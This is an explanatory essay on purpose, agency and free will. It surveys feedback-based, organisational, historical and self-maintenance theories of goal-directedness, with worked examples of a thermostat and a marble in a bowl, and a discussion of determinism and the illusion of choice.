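# Purpose, agency and the illusion of choice

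## What the question is and the terms it needs

Purpose, agency and free will are connected topics in philosophy. A process is purposeful, or goal-directed, if it is in some sense aimed at an outcome. An agent is something that acts, rather than something in which events merely happen. Free will is, roughly, the control over one's conduct that makes an act a free choice. Many philosophers think nobody can deserve praise or blame without it. Philosophers disagree about what each of the three requires, and about whether the words describe the world or only how people see it.

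Seven cases help to keep the topics apart:

- A marble, released at the rim of a bowl, rolls down and settles at the bottom. It ends up there from any point on the rim, and it goes back there after a nudge.
- A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets colder than the setting, and off again when the room is warm enough.
- A bacterium swims towards sugar, following the rise in concentration through the water.
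- A tadpole becomes a frog.
- Natural selection, over many generations, leaves a population of animals better suited to the place where they live.
- A sleepwalker gets out of bed, opens a door and goes down the stairs.
- A person in a restaurant reads the menu, hesitates between the pork and the veal, and orders the pork.

Most people would say that the diner has a purpose, acts and chooses freely, and that the marble does none of these things. The cases in between are harder to judge, and not all for the same reason.

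### Purposeful, agent, free

What makes a process purposeful? *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wanted a definition that excluded a marble coming to rest, because that just results from simple physical law. He also wanted the definition to include a tadpole's development into a frog, though he saw no useful sense in which the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire for a frog or a belief about one. Someone can agree with Nagel that this development is purposeful without deciding whether the tadpole is an agent when it darts away from a shadow.

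When we discuss purpose, we need to distinguish natural selection from the organisms it produces. As Okasha notes, Darwinism gives up the idea that evolution itself is heading somewhere, but this is compatible with saying that organisms pursue goals.

Researchers on animal behaviour often reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the goal, which excludes an insect flying towards a light by instinct. Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr used the term more broadly and would have included the insect. The broad usage is more convenient for comparing theories because its definition leaves open whether purpose needs a mind.

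What makes something an agent is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) contrasts picking up a cup of coffee, which a person does, with the beating of her heart, which she merely undergoes, even though it serves her well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and describes a dispute over what that capacity requires. On the standard conception, it requires the ability to act intentionally. Unintended acts still count if they come from intended ones. For example, if you turn on the light and so alert a burglar you didn't know was there, alerting the burglar is also something you did. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a much less demanding view in 2009, on which an agent need only be a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its interactions with them in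 line with a goal and sustains itself through its metabolism. Bacteria meet these conditions without representing any goal, but a thermostat doesn't because it has no metabolism. Both sides can agree that a bacterium swims purposefully, so their disagreement is about what counts as agency.

The sleepwalker is also a hard case because sleepwalkers are not all in the same state. *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* examined sleepwalking and related disorders, in which people partly wake from deep sleep. Patients reported some conscious experience after 81% of episodes and none after 19%. Some described dreamlike scenes in which they were deliberately interacting with their surroundings. The same sleepwalker may therefore be acting on one night and not on another.

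The remaining question is what makes an act a free choice, and here too the earlier answer does not settle the later one. Harry Frankfurt gives the example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a spider directing the movements of its own legs as it crosses a table. One can accept that the spider is doing something, in a low-level way, without having a view on whether it could have stayed where it was. Similarly, there is little doubt that the diner ordered the pork intentionally, but philosophers have debated for centuries whether such choices are free.

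### Goals that lie in the future

A function is what a part or trait is for, while a goal is what an activity, or the organism doing it, is aimed at. So it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Philosophers of biology used to concentrate on functions, but interest in the goals of whole organisms has recently revived, as Nahas and Sachs describe in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*

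Explaining behavior by its goal raises an old problem. If we say that a salmon swims upriver in order to reach the stream where it hatched, we explain what it is doing now by something that has not happened yet. Causes come before their effects, so it is unclear how the arrival can explain the swimming. The problem is worse if the stream has dried up, a case Okasha raises in a different context, because the salmon still swims even though there will never be an arrival to cause it.

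The usual answer is that some present state causes the behaviour. The diner reads the menu because she now wants to eat, and she wants this whether or not the food ever comes. Mayr gave this type of answer for living things in general. He proposed that an evolved program, in place before the process starts, encodes the endpoint and guides the process towards it. For the thermostat, the present state is the setting and the mechanism that corrects departures from it.

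This answer removes the mystery about time, but it doesn't explain what purpose is. The marble also has a present state (its position on the slope and the pull of gravity) that leads reliably to a later one. So a theory of purpose has to specify which kinds of present state make a process purposeful, and the theories differ on this.

One candidate is a state of mind, and two words for such states are easy to confuse. Intentionality is the property of being about something. The diner's belief that the veal comes with potatoes has it, and so does her memory of the last time she ate there. An intention is the state of meaning to do something, such as her intention to order the pork. Every intention has intentionality, since it is about the thing one means to do, but most states with intentionality are not intentions. (Philosophers of action add to the muddle by also using "intentionality" for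 an act's being done on purpose.)

### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines it more exactly as the thesis that a complete description of the world at any time and a complete statement of the laws together entail every truth about later times. If determinism is true, the state of the world a million years ago, plus the laws, entails that the diner orders the pork tonight. This doesn't imply that anyone could have predicted the order in practice, or that her hesitation made no difference, since it may have been one of the steps that led her to order the pork.

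Whether determinism is true is a separate question from what would follow if it were. The philosopher Searle (2007), in *Neuroscience, Intentionality and Free Will*, says that physics has not been deterministic at the most basic level since quantum mechanics, though the indeterminacies tend to cancel out in larger objects. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, however, so his claim about the basic level is not settled. Searle says nobody yet knows whether the brain is a deterministic system.

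Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. For early compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes, the diner is free if she does what she wants and nothing stops her. She would be unfree if someone held a hand over her mouth to keep her from ordering. Searle (2010), in *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, rejects compatibilism but illustrates the sense of "free" it relies on with the example of people who march with signs demanding freedom. They want the government to restrict them less, and have no complaint against the laws of causation.

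Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. A driver who comes to a junction where every road but one is closed has no choice of route, even if she likes the road she takes and doesn't notice the barriers. Incompatibilists think that determinism would put everyone in her position all the time, or else that it would place the real source of our acts in a past we had no part in. Incompatibilism alone doesn't settle whether anyone is free.

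Libertarianism (unrelated to the political view) adds that we have free will, and that determinism is therefore false. On this view, the diner could have ordered the veal even if everything up to that moment had been exactly the same, including her tastes, her hunger and her thoughts.

Free will scepticism is the view that nobody has the free will needed to deserve praise or blame. Suppose the diner slips out without paying. A sceptic can want her to pay, and want to discourage her from doing it again, while denying that she deserves blame. Many sceptics argue from determinism, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a few philosophers hold that free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true.

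### Two illusions under one name

People who call free will an illusion may have either of two mistakes in mind.

The illusion of choice is the false impression that more than one option is metaphysically open to a person, meaning possible given the actual past and the laws of nature. Before a diner decides between two dishes, both are epistemically open to her, meaning possible as far as she knows. She can be right about that even in a deterministic world. She is under an illusion only if she also has the impression that the past and the laws leave her able to order either dish, when in fact they rule one out.

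Searle describes the experience behind this impression as a gap. People are aware of their reasons but don't normally feel that those reasons force their decision. After deciding, they still have to start, and if the task is long, like learning French, they have to keep at it. They experience no such gap in digestion, or in seeing an object in plain view. This description seems right for ordinary decisions, though compulsion and addiction are exceptions. Searle is clear that the experience can't settle whether there is a corresponding break in the chain of causes.

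The other mistake is the illusion of conscious causation, the false impression that one's conscious decision produced one's action. For example, a driver brakes for a child and remembers deciding to brake, although her foot began moving before she decided.

A person could be subject to either illusion without the other. Suppose determinism is true and the diner's conscious decision causes her to say "pork". She is right that her decision produced the order, and wrong only if she thinks the veal was metaphysically open. Suppose instead that an undetermined event in her brain, of which she is unaware, leads her to order the pork, and that she feels she has decided only when she is already speaking. Both orders were possible, but she is wrong about the part her conscious decision played.

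Mixing up the two leads people to misread experiments. In the experiments that the physiologist Benjamin Libet made famous, people pressed a button whenever they liked and noted on a clock when they had decided to. According to Searle, activity in a brain area involved in movement rose two to three hundred milliseconds before the moment they reported. This early signal is at most a reason to doubt that the conscious decision started the movement. It does not show that the past and the laws of nature allowed only one outcome, though many took it as evidence for determinism. Libet himself thought that people could still call the movement off. The doubt about conscious decisions is also contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the radical conclusions drawn from this work are now widely thought to rest on faulty grounds.

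### The claim to be tested

If choice is an illusion, it may be one we need in order to deliberate. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, holds that a person who deliberates must take for granted that each option under consideration is open, though what "open" means here is disputed. Hector-Neri Castañeda, whom Kapitan quotes, allowed that this presupposition might be false, in which case we are "condemned to presuppose a falsehood" whenever we think about what to do. Searle concludes that if determinism is true, every voluntary act of a person's life, down to choosing chocolate over vanilla ice cream, rests on a false presupposition. He adds that a determinist cannot avoid the presupposition by telling the waiter that she will wait and see what she orders, because she can make sense of her refusal to choose only as something she freely does.

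These remarks are about beings who already deliberate and act, and they leave room for simpler kinds of agent. A stronger claim would make liability to error part of what an agent is, so that nothing is an agent unless it is capable of an illusion of choice. A diner whose options really are open would meet this condition, because she could be under an illusion even though she is not. Versions of the claim differ over how broadly to read "capable". But the claim would tie agency to the impression of free choice after all, and it would rule out the bacterium and the spider unless they, too, can mistake a closed option for an open one.

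## Purpose as self-correcting behaviour

A thermostat corrects departures from its setting, yet few people would say it has a mind. If such self-correction is enough for purpose, then purpose doesn't require a mind. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, made the classic argument for this view in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They proposed studying animals and machines by the same method, in which an observer records what an object does to its surroundings and which outside events change it, and ignores its materials and how its parts fit together.

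### Which machines have purposes

Rosenblueth and colleagues first divide behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. A stone in flight is passive because the thrower supplied the energy, and so is a soaring bird, because the air supplies it. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. For a cat chasing a mouse, the goal is to be where the mouse is.

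"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that not all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels to favour no outcome. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not work towards a final state. People can fire a gun at random, so reaching a target is not part of how the gun itself works. A target-seeking torpedo is different because the machine itself does the seeking. What a machine is for can therefore differ from the goal of its own behaviour. A navy builds a homing torpedo to sink ships, but one that steers by sound may chase a noisy decoy instead.

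A homing torpedo steers by negative feedback, using the gap between where it is heading and where the target is to make corrections that shrink the gap. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow write that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back," because signals from the goal have to direct the behaviour at some time. This claim is too strong for their own classification, which includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. One of their examples is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, although it saw the frog first. Another is a machine that someone sets to hit a light it can't detect, so it never receives a signal from the goal. The claim seems best read as covering only what they call teleological behaviour, meaning purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback.

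The case for leaving out the mind is strongest where they discuss human movement. When you lift a glass of water to your mouth, you choose to drink, but you don't choose which muscles contract or in what order. Something has to steer the hand. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement, the hand swings back and forth more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. A self-steering machine that overcorrects goes wrong in the same way. The patient presumably wants the water as much as anyone would, so wanting it is not enough to carry out the purpose. (This is evidence that people need feedback to succeed. It doesn't show that feedback without any wanting amounts to purpose.)

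The classification also leads from simple purposes to complex ones without adding a new ingredient. An amoeba follows a source, apparently without predicting where it will go. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that humans may differ from other mammals in how many such predictions they can combine. None of this needs a cause in the future, since the torpedo turns in response to the sound reaching it now.

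### A room, a window and a marble

Suppose a room is at 10 degrees and the target is 20. The heater works harder the further the room is from the target, so that every ten minutes it closes half the remaining gap:

next gap = ½ × present gap

The room goes to 15 degrees, then 17.5, then 18.75. Someone then opens a window briefly, and the room falls to 12. The heater needs no information about the window, because it applies the same rule to the new gap of 8 degrees. The room goes to 16, 18 and 19.

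| Step | Room (°C) | Gap to target (°C) | Marble's distance from the bottom (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Disturbance | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 19 | 1 | 1 |

The size of the correction matters. If a machine that can both heat and cool corrects by *k* times the gap, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − *k*. With *k* at 2.5, the room would go from 10 degrees to 35, then to −2.5, then to 53.75, much like the patient's hand. Self-correction can also fall short. If the window stays open and cools the room by 3 degrees at every step, the original heater warms the room to only 14 degrees, because at that point half the gap is 3 degrees and the heater adds only as much as the window removes.

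The last column of the table is for a marble in a shallow bowl of thick syrup. The bowl's slope is proportional to the distance from the bottom, and so is the push towards the bottom. In syrup the marble's speed is proportional to the push, so it covers half the remaining distance in each equal interval. Moving the marble out to 8 centimetres with a finger corresponds to opening the window. A steady push can hold the marble away from the bottom, just as the open window holds the room below 20.

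The equation therefore doesn't distinguish the heater from the marble. Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that the marble is passive, since whoever lifted it to the rim supplied its energy. But by that rule a vulture soaring towards a carcass is also passive and so has no purpose, which is hard to accept. They could also answer that the heater, unlike the marble, has a sensor that measures the gap. That difference seems real, but it concerns how the parts work, which their method leaves out.

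### Nagel's and Sommerhoff's repair

Gerd Sommerhoff, in a 1950 book, and later Ernest Nagel tried to explain goal-directed behaviour by how a system is organised. In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), Nagel called this the system-property view. According to Okasha, it was meant to cover people, machines and organisms that can't have intentions, and Nagel thought no view based on intention could cover all three.

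Persistence and plasticity are two marks of a goal-directed system. It returns to a path towards an end after a disturbance, and it can reach that end from many starting points. Nagel's example is the water content of blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. Bedau describes the mechanism in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If you drink or sweat a lot, both rates change until the water content is back near 90%.

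The marble is persistent and plastic too, so Nagel, following Sommerhoff, added a third condition, which he called orthogonality. The variables that govern the system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. He illustrates this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms, because only the linkage ties them together. By contrast, Nagel thought that the force pushing back a marble or a pendulum was never independent of its displacement.

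It is hard to say exactly which variables have to be independent for a system to have a goal. Bedau tries six versions of the requirement, and each one either includes something without a goal or excludes something with one. If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the temperature of the band both affect it. If both variables have to help restore the system, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. If they also have to be coordinated, the control of blood water is excluded, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. Requiring the correction to be independent of the disturbance would exclude working controllers, whose corrections depend on the disturbance. Requiring complicated causal connections doesn't help either, because Bedau can imagine a contraption with no goal in which the length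 of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Nagel's own final version is better, but it still fails to exclude the marble. It asks that the disturbance and the correction be independent apart from the connection that the system itself creates, as the linkage does in the steam engine. Bedau replies that the marble passes this test too, because if you shatter the bowl, nothing pushes the marble back. Reshaping the bowl would make the same point, and it avoids the objection that shattering the bowl just abolishes the correction, whereas unhitching the governor leaves its arms free to vary. Gravity alone doesn't fix how hard a bowl pushes back a marble at a given distance from the bottom. A steep bowl pushes harder than a shallow one, and varying the shape could produce a wide range of pushes. The shape of the bowl ties the push to the distance, just as the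 linkage ties the arms to the engine.

Bedau thinks self-correction is not enough for purpose, because purposeful behaviour must also have value. If an animal's organ of balance worked like a marble in a bowl, the marble's return to the bottom would help the animal keep upright. It would then look like part of something purposeful, though the physics would be the same as for any marble in a bowl. He concludes that purposeful behaviour has to be good for something that has interests of its own. That thing doesn't need a mind, since water is good for a plant in this sense.

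### The goal that isn't there

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the problems started with the 1943 definitions. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, a motionless object with things moving around it is behaving. This objection is easy to answer, because a lamp-post that cars drive past supplies no energy, so its behaviour is passive and the question of purpose doesn't arise.

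Taylor's more important complaint is about the word "correlation", which the 1943 article doesn't define. He takes it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. But a car that runs out of petrol also ends up in a definite relation to something, such as being four miles from the nearest town. Almost any result could then count as a goal unless somebody picks out the real ones, and Taylor suspected that people who do this for machines tacitly rely on human purposes.

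Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that Taylor had objected to almost everything in their article and had offered no account of his own. In a rejoinder, Taylor agreed that he had offered no account but denied that this weakened his criticisms. He then proposed that behaviour is purposeful only if the agent desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he never thought about it. Taylor also remarked that the feedback view was old. Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had discussed much the same idea more than thirty years earlier, though he tied purpose to what the agent expects.

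Disturbing a system and seeing what it restores partly answers Taylor's worry about picking out goals. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. Experiments with artificial light could show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant rather than, for example, moving to set depths at set times. The car fails such a test because it stays where it is when pushed a mile down the road, although the marble passes. The feedback view has also kept some defenders. Falk (1981), in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, argued against Taylor that negative feedback does explain what purposiveness is, and that evolution accounts for the feedback systems found in nature.

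The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed a different problem in 1959, which is that the goal may not exist. Suppose an explorer spends years looking for a city of gold that was never there. Her search is as purposeful as any, but she can't reach a "correlation" with a city that doesn't exist, or correct her course using signals from it. The salmon whose home stream has dried up is in a similar position.

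The heated room suggests a reply. Even if the room never reaches 20 degrees, the controller can compare its temperature with the setting on the dial. The explorer can likewise compare each valley with an idea of the city. This is probably the best reply available, but it gives up on defining purpose by behaviour alone, because the goal now depends on something inside the system that represents the outcome. Okasha thinks that attempts to make the system-property view work have arguably failed, and he sees more promise in an inner representation of the goal, which need not be conscious. He also notes that persistence is a rather poor description of how people behave. A diner who orders the pork but leaves on hearing that it will take an hour still had a purpose when she ordered.

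Nahas (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Organisms as Agents*, that the 1943 account doesn't specify whose goal it is. On this view, a goal has to belong to an agent. An organism's activity is directed towards its own growth and survival, while an artifact gets its purpose from the people who make or use it. The torpedo that chases a decoy is an awkward case for this view because nobody in the navy wanted it to do that. But Nahas could answer that the chase is a mistake only by the navy's standards, since neither hitting nor missing the decoy is a success for the torpedo. The disagreement is over whether something can have a goal if nothing can go well or badly for it. Feedback lets a system detect and reduce its distance from a target, but it doesn't make reaching the target good for the system.

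### Guidance from outside

Nagel did not want to count the marble as goal-directed. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, do count it, though only to a very small degree. Their field theory explains persistence and plasticity by a large field that surrounds the goal-directed thing and guides it. For example, a ship's noise fills the water around it, so a homing torpedo can pick up guidance wherever it starts and wherever it strays.

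A dung beetle leaving a dung pile needs to roll its ball away in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Uneven ground keeps turning it off course, and it corrects its direction using the Milky Way, which stays in view wherever the beetle wanders. The guiding field can also be inside the organism. In a fruit fly embryo, chemical gradients along the length of the body guide its division into segments. On this theory, the beetle is far more goal-directed than the ball in the bowl because it contains many guided systems, some nested inside others, while the ball is a single object in a single field.

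If we count the marble in the bowl as goal-directed, we again face the worry that nearly everything will have a goal. McShea and Babcock say that a thrown ball lacks persistence because it doesn't return to its path after a gust of wind. But it still falls to the ground wherever the wind takes it, in the same gravitational field that guides the marble. Whether the ball counts as goal-directed seems to depend on which goal we pick for it, which was Taylor's problem.

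The field probably doesn't supply the goal either. A ship's noise could guide a torpedo towards the ship or, with the steering reversed, away from it, and a beetle could use the Milky Way to roll its ball in any direction. McShea and Babcock are right that a guided thing needs outside information to find its way, but its internal mechanism determines whether the goal is to reach the ship or avoid it.

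McShea and Babcock also deny that human intention is a separate kind of purpose. When a man sets out to post a letter, a neighbour may stop him for a chat and a dog may chase him off the pavement, but his desire to post the letter brings him back to his route. They propose that such a desire is a field, perhaps a broad pattern of activity in the brain, which surrounds and guides smaller mechanisms for thought and movement. This would help with the case of the explorer, because her own desire would guide her even if the city didn't exist. However, they call this part of the theory speculative and say that it has no positive support so far. They accept that the ball in the bowl considers no alternatives and makes no decisions, but claim that a person's wanting has the same basic structure as the ball's motion, despite the huge difference in complexity.

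### Being free of a field

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, add that anything goal-directed has to be partly free. A lion often fails to catch a gazelle, which is why we say that it tries. If it never failed, it would not need to try. They define freedom as movement that is independent of a particular field. A torpedo that heads straight for a ship is not free of the ship's sound field, because it moves exactly as the field directs.

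Freedom from a guiding field can come from a collision, as when a grain of sand turns a bacterium away from its food or one bus passenger knocks another sideways. It can come from a second field, as when wind blows a beach ball upstream, making it partly free of the river carrying it. It can also come from inside. A bacterium swims in straight runs, which are longer when it is heading towards more food. Between runs it tumbles, which points it in a random direction. The food gradient lengthens the runs, but the cell's own machinery produces the tumbles. Babcock and McShea put a person who ignores an employer's demand to work harder in this last group. Only this group is close to what people normally mean by freedom.

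Self-correction seems too strong a condition on purpose if it requires actual deviations. A torpedo that runs straight to its target through still water is surely as goal-directed as one that snags on kelp along the way, because it too would correct its course if something knocked it off.

Both kinds of torpedo can work even if only one future is possible. Babcock and McShea illustrate this with a helium balloon drifting round a room. Even if physical laws fix every collision, each atom is free relative to the balloon, because the balloon's drift doesn't determine where the atom goes inside it. Rosenblueth and colleagues had also said that teleology, in their sense, is compatible with determinism. In the heated room, the temperature at each step and the state of the window determine the temperature at the next step, and the heater still works towards 20 degrees.

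## Purpose from natural selection or self-maintenance

A heater and a marble rolling in a bowl of syrup can follow the same equation, but we explain them differently. The heater comes on in a cold room because this warms the room, and an engineer built it to come on for that reason. Rolling takes the marble to the bottom of the bowl, but that isn't why it rolls. The philosopher Larry Wright based a theory of purpose on this kind of difference in the 1970s. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's 1973 article with redirecting the debate about what parts and traits are for.

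### Wright's formula

Koons (1998) states the formula, which he finds both in Wright and in the philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the feedback view). Something B happens for the sake of an outcome G if:

- B tends to bring about G, and
- B happens because it tends to bring about G.

A heart's beating tends to move blood round the body. Hearts beat today because the beating of earlier hearts moved blood and so kept the animals' ancestors alive long enough to reproduce. A rat's pressing a lever tends to deliver food, and the rat presses it because earlier presses brought food. The diner's raising her hand tends to bring the waiter, and she raises it because she expects it to.

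The formula covers a heart, a habit and a deliberate act because it doesn't specify how the tendency explains the behaviour. Only the deliberate act, the diner calling the waiter, requires a belief about the result. None of the three requires a future cause, because the tendency already exists even if the waiter never comes.

A trait's history also provides a standard for when it fails. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru repeats the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of sperm, which are for fertilising eggs although most never do. Similarly, a heart that stops beating has failed to do what hearts are for, whatever anyone wants from it.

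The formula has more trouble with an explorer who looks for a city of gold that never existed, because her search can't tend to find it. She searches because she believes she will find the city, but then the explanation is her belief, not the tendency that the formula relies on. The salmon whose home stream has dried up is an easier case, because swimming upriver has generally taken salmon home.

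The formula also applies to things that have no purpose. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse described a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas, but passes out before he can mend it. The leak keeps him unconscious, which is why it continues. By Wright's formula, the purpose of the leak is to knock him out. To avoid results like this, many later theories require that the purposes of living things come from natural selection, although Capraru thinks this requirement rules out some genuine purposes.

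Defining function by natural selection can still count too many effects as functions. The philosopher Buller discusses a gene called a segregation distorter, which disables sperm carrying the rival version of the gene. In a male with one copy, 95 to 99% of working sperm carry the gene, so he passes it to nearly all his offspring. A male with two copies is sterile or dies before he can breed. Disabling rival sperm explains why the gene survives, yet biologists don't call this its function. They may be reserving the word for effects that help the organism. If so, whether an effect is a function depends on whom it benefits as well as on its history of selection.

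### Mayr's evolved programs

Mayr held that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program guides it, and that the process stops when it reaches its endpoint. Okasha gives some of Mayr's examples. The goal of meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, is to produce cells with a single set of chromosomes. The goal of a bacterium's swimming may be to reach water with more oxygen. By "program" Mayr mainly meant instructions in DNA, but he distinguished closed programs, which the genes fix, from open ones, which learning can change. He thought that feedback makes such processes more precise but does not make them goal-directed.

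Mayr put automatic processes, which he called teleomatic, in a separate class. A stone that falls down a well also reaches an endpoint, but by physical law alone, without a program.

Nagel thought this classification went wrong in both directions. The knee reflex is programmed but doesn't seem to have a goal. The workings of a clock are automatic, so Mayr should have excluded them, but he wanted to count them as goal-directed. The clock is a problem for Mayr's consistency. The knee reflex is a less clear counterexample, because it also helps people stay upright when a knee starts to give way. Mayr could say that the reflex has that goal and that a doctor's hammer sets it off when there is nothing to correct.

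Nagel's main objection was that nobody can see the program. We judge that a salmon is heading home from its behaviour, so he concluded that the definition of goal-directedness should rest on behaviour too. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we tell that it is. People recognised gold long before they knew about atoms, but its atomic structure is what makes it gold.

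Okasha has a better reason for doubting Mayr's view, which is that the genome doesn't work much like a program. Which genes are active often depends on outside triggers, so it is hard to maintain that instructions in the DNA start and direct the process. Okasha also thinks Mayr can't easily explain why conscious human purposes belong in the same class as a tadpole's development. An inner representation of the goal would explain the human case, but in the tadpole's case the genes would probably have to represent the frog. Some philosophers defend that idea, but it is more controversial than the idea that a brain represents things.

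### What the plankton are after

Function and goal usually coincide. Attracting mates, for example, is both the function and the goal of a bird's courtship dance. Wright thought the plankton in his example were an exception. The goal of their daily movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Oxygen levels normally vary with sunlight, and he said the function of the movement is to secure a steady supply of oxygen.

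Okasha corrects the biology, noting that light is the main cue the plankton respond to, but the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators. He agrees that a goal and a function can differ when they merely tend to occur together. But if the goal causes the benefit, selection has favoured the goal too, and we could call either one the function.

Avoiding predators may be a case of this second kind. If fish can't see plankton in dim water, the dimness protects the plankton, so reaching dim water is part of the function too. An experiment could still separate tracking light from avoiding predators, because plankton that follow a lamp in a tank without fish are tracking light but gain no safety.

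The historical view doesn't single out one goal for the plankton's movement. The movement leads to dim light, which leads to safety, then survival, then more offspring. It exists because it tended to bring about all four effects, so all four count as its goals under Wright's formula. Okasha accepts that choosing one effect in such a chain is partly a matter of convention. To say that the plankton's goal is dim light in particular, we have to look at how they work now.

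### Whether evolution has a purpose

Natural selection can itself look purposeful. If a disaster pushes a population of birds away from the body size that suits their island, selection tends to return the population to that size. This resembles the persistence of a goal-directed system, so a definition of purpose based on behaviour alone might have to include natural selection.

Natural selection has no purpose under Wright's formula. It tends to leave organisms better adapted, but it happens because organisms vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, not because of that tendency. It has no purpose on Mayr's view either, because no program specifies the outcome of evolution in advance.

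Pumping is the purpose of a heart because it explains why hearts exist, and this explanation doesn't require selection to have a purpose of its own. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 for this kind of purposiveness, which belongs to organisms and doesn't imply that evolution follows a plan. Most participants in this debate accept some version of the distinction between purposive organisms and a purposive evolution.

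### Having something at stake

Some critics think the historical view explains purpose away. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, it is still disputed whether the view accounts for purpose or reduces it to a by-product of evolution. The alternative is to look for purpose in what an organism is doing now to stay alive.

The philosopher Hans Jonas laid the groundwork for this in an early-1950s critique of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. He imagined a human pilot steering a torpedo, where the purpose is the pilot's and the torpedo is an instrument. Jonas saw no reason to think that replacing the pilot with a device that steers by feedback would transfer the purpose to the device, or to the torpedo as a whole. He argued that animals may require feedback, but they act because of what they need or care about, whereas the torpedo has no needs.

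A thermostat also doesn't have to keep running to continue existing. If you switch it off in May, it will work again in October. But an animal has to keep breathing and eating or it will cease to exist, so some outcomes are good for it and others are bad.

Jonas also thought that science could never discover this need. In his view, a disembodied mind that knew all the laws of physics would see only particles in motion, whereas we can tell that other things are alive because we are alive ourselves. His view is too pessimistic if need has a physical description, and later researchers have proposed one.

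Nahas and Sachs explain self-maintenance with the biologist Stuart Kauffman's example of a cannon. Its walls channel the energy of the exploding gunpowder to drive the ball forward, but the explosion does nothing to rebuild the walls. In a cell, the parts that channel energy also use it to build and repair one another. For example, a membrane keeps enzymes together, and enzymes help make the membrane. Researchers call this circle "closure of constraints". The cell's activity keeps it in existence, so staying in existence counts as its goal.

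A candle flame also seems to help maintain itself, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Terrence Deacon, who has a related theory, replies that flames and whirlpools are products of their surroundings and have no unified structure that helps to maintain them. But a flame helps to keep itself burning even though it doesn't make its own wick, which suggests that self-maintenance comes in degrees.

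### From staying alive to reaching for a toy

Most of what people and animals do is only distantly related to survival. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to extend the self-maintenance view to everyday behaviour. They treat a goal as a state towards which behaviour tends, as the marble tends towards the bottom of the bowl, but add that this is not enough. If a goal were just wherever a thing ends up, nothing could fail, and the goal of every living thing would be to die.

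They therefore require the goal to shape the behaviour from beginning to end. If you come across a 50-euro note on a walk, you weren't walking to find it, although you do bend down to pick it up. They also require that you can adjust to disturbances and find a way round obstacles. Finally, failure has to affect what you do next. You might try again in another way, or give up and turn to something else that fits with your other goals. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme does neither.

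Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a mistake infants make at around 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches in A again. The search still seems purposeful, because infants correct their course if the target moves, and they look at the people around them more after searching in the wrong place. According to Barandiaran and Rama, the habit of going to A grows stronger with each repetition and conflicts with the infant's memory of the toy at B.

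This explains how a search can be mistaken by the infant's own standards, without referring to the infant's ancestors. The connection with self-maintenance is weaker, because an infant who never finds the toy is in no danger. Barandiaran and Rama answer that habits also maintain themselves, since acting on a habit strengthens it, and that behaviour ultimately preserves an agent's whole network of habits. This may be right, but losing a habit is very different from starving.

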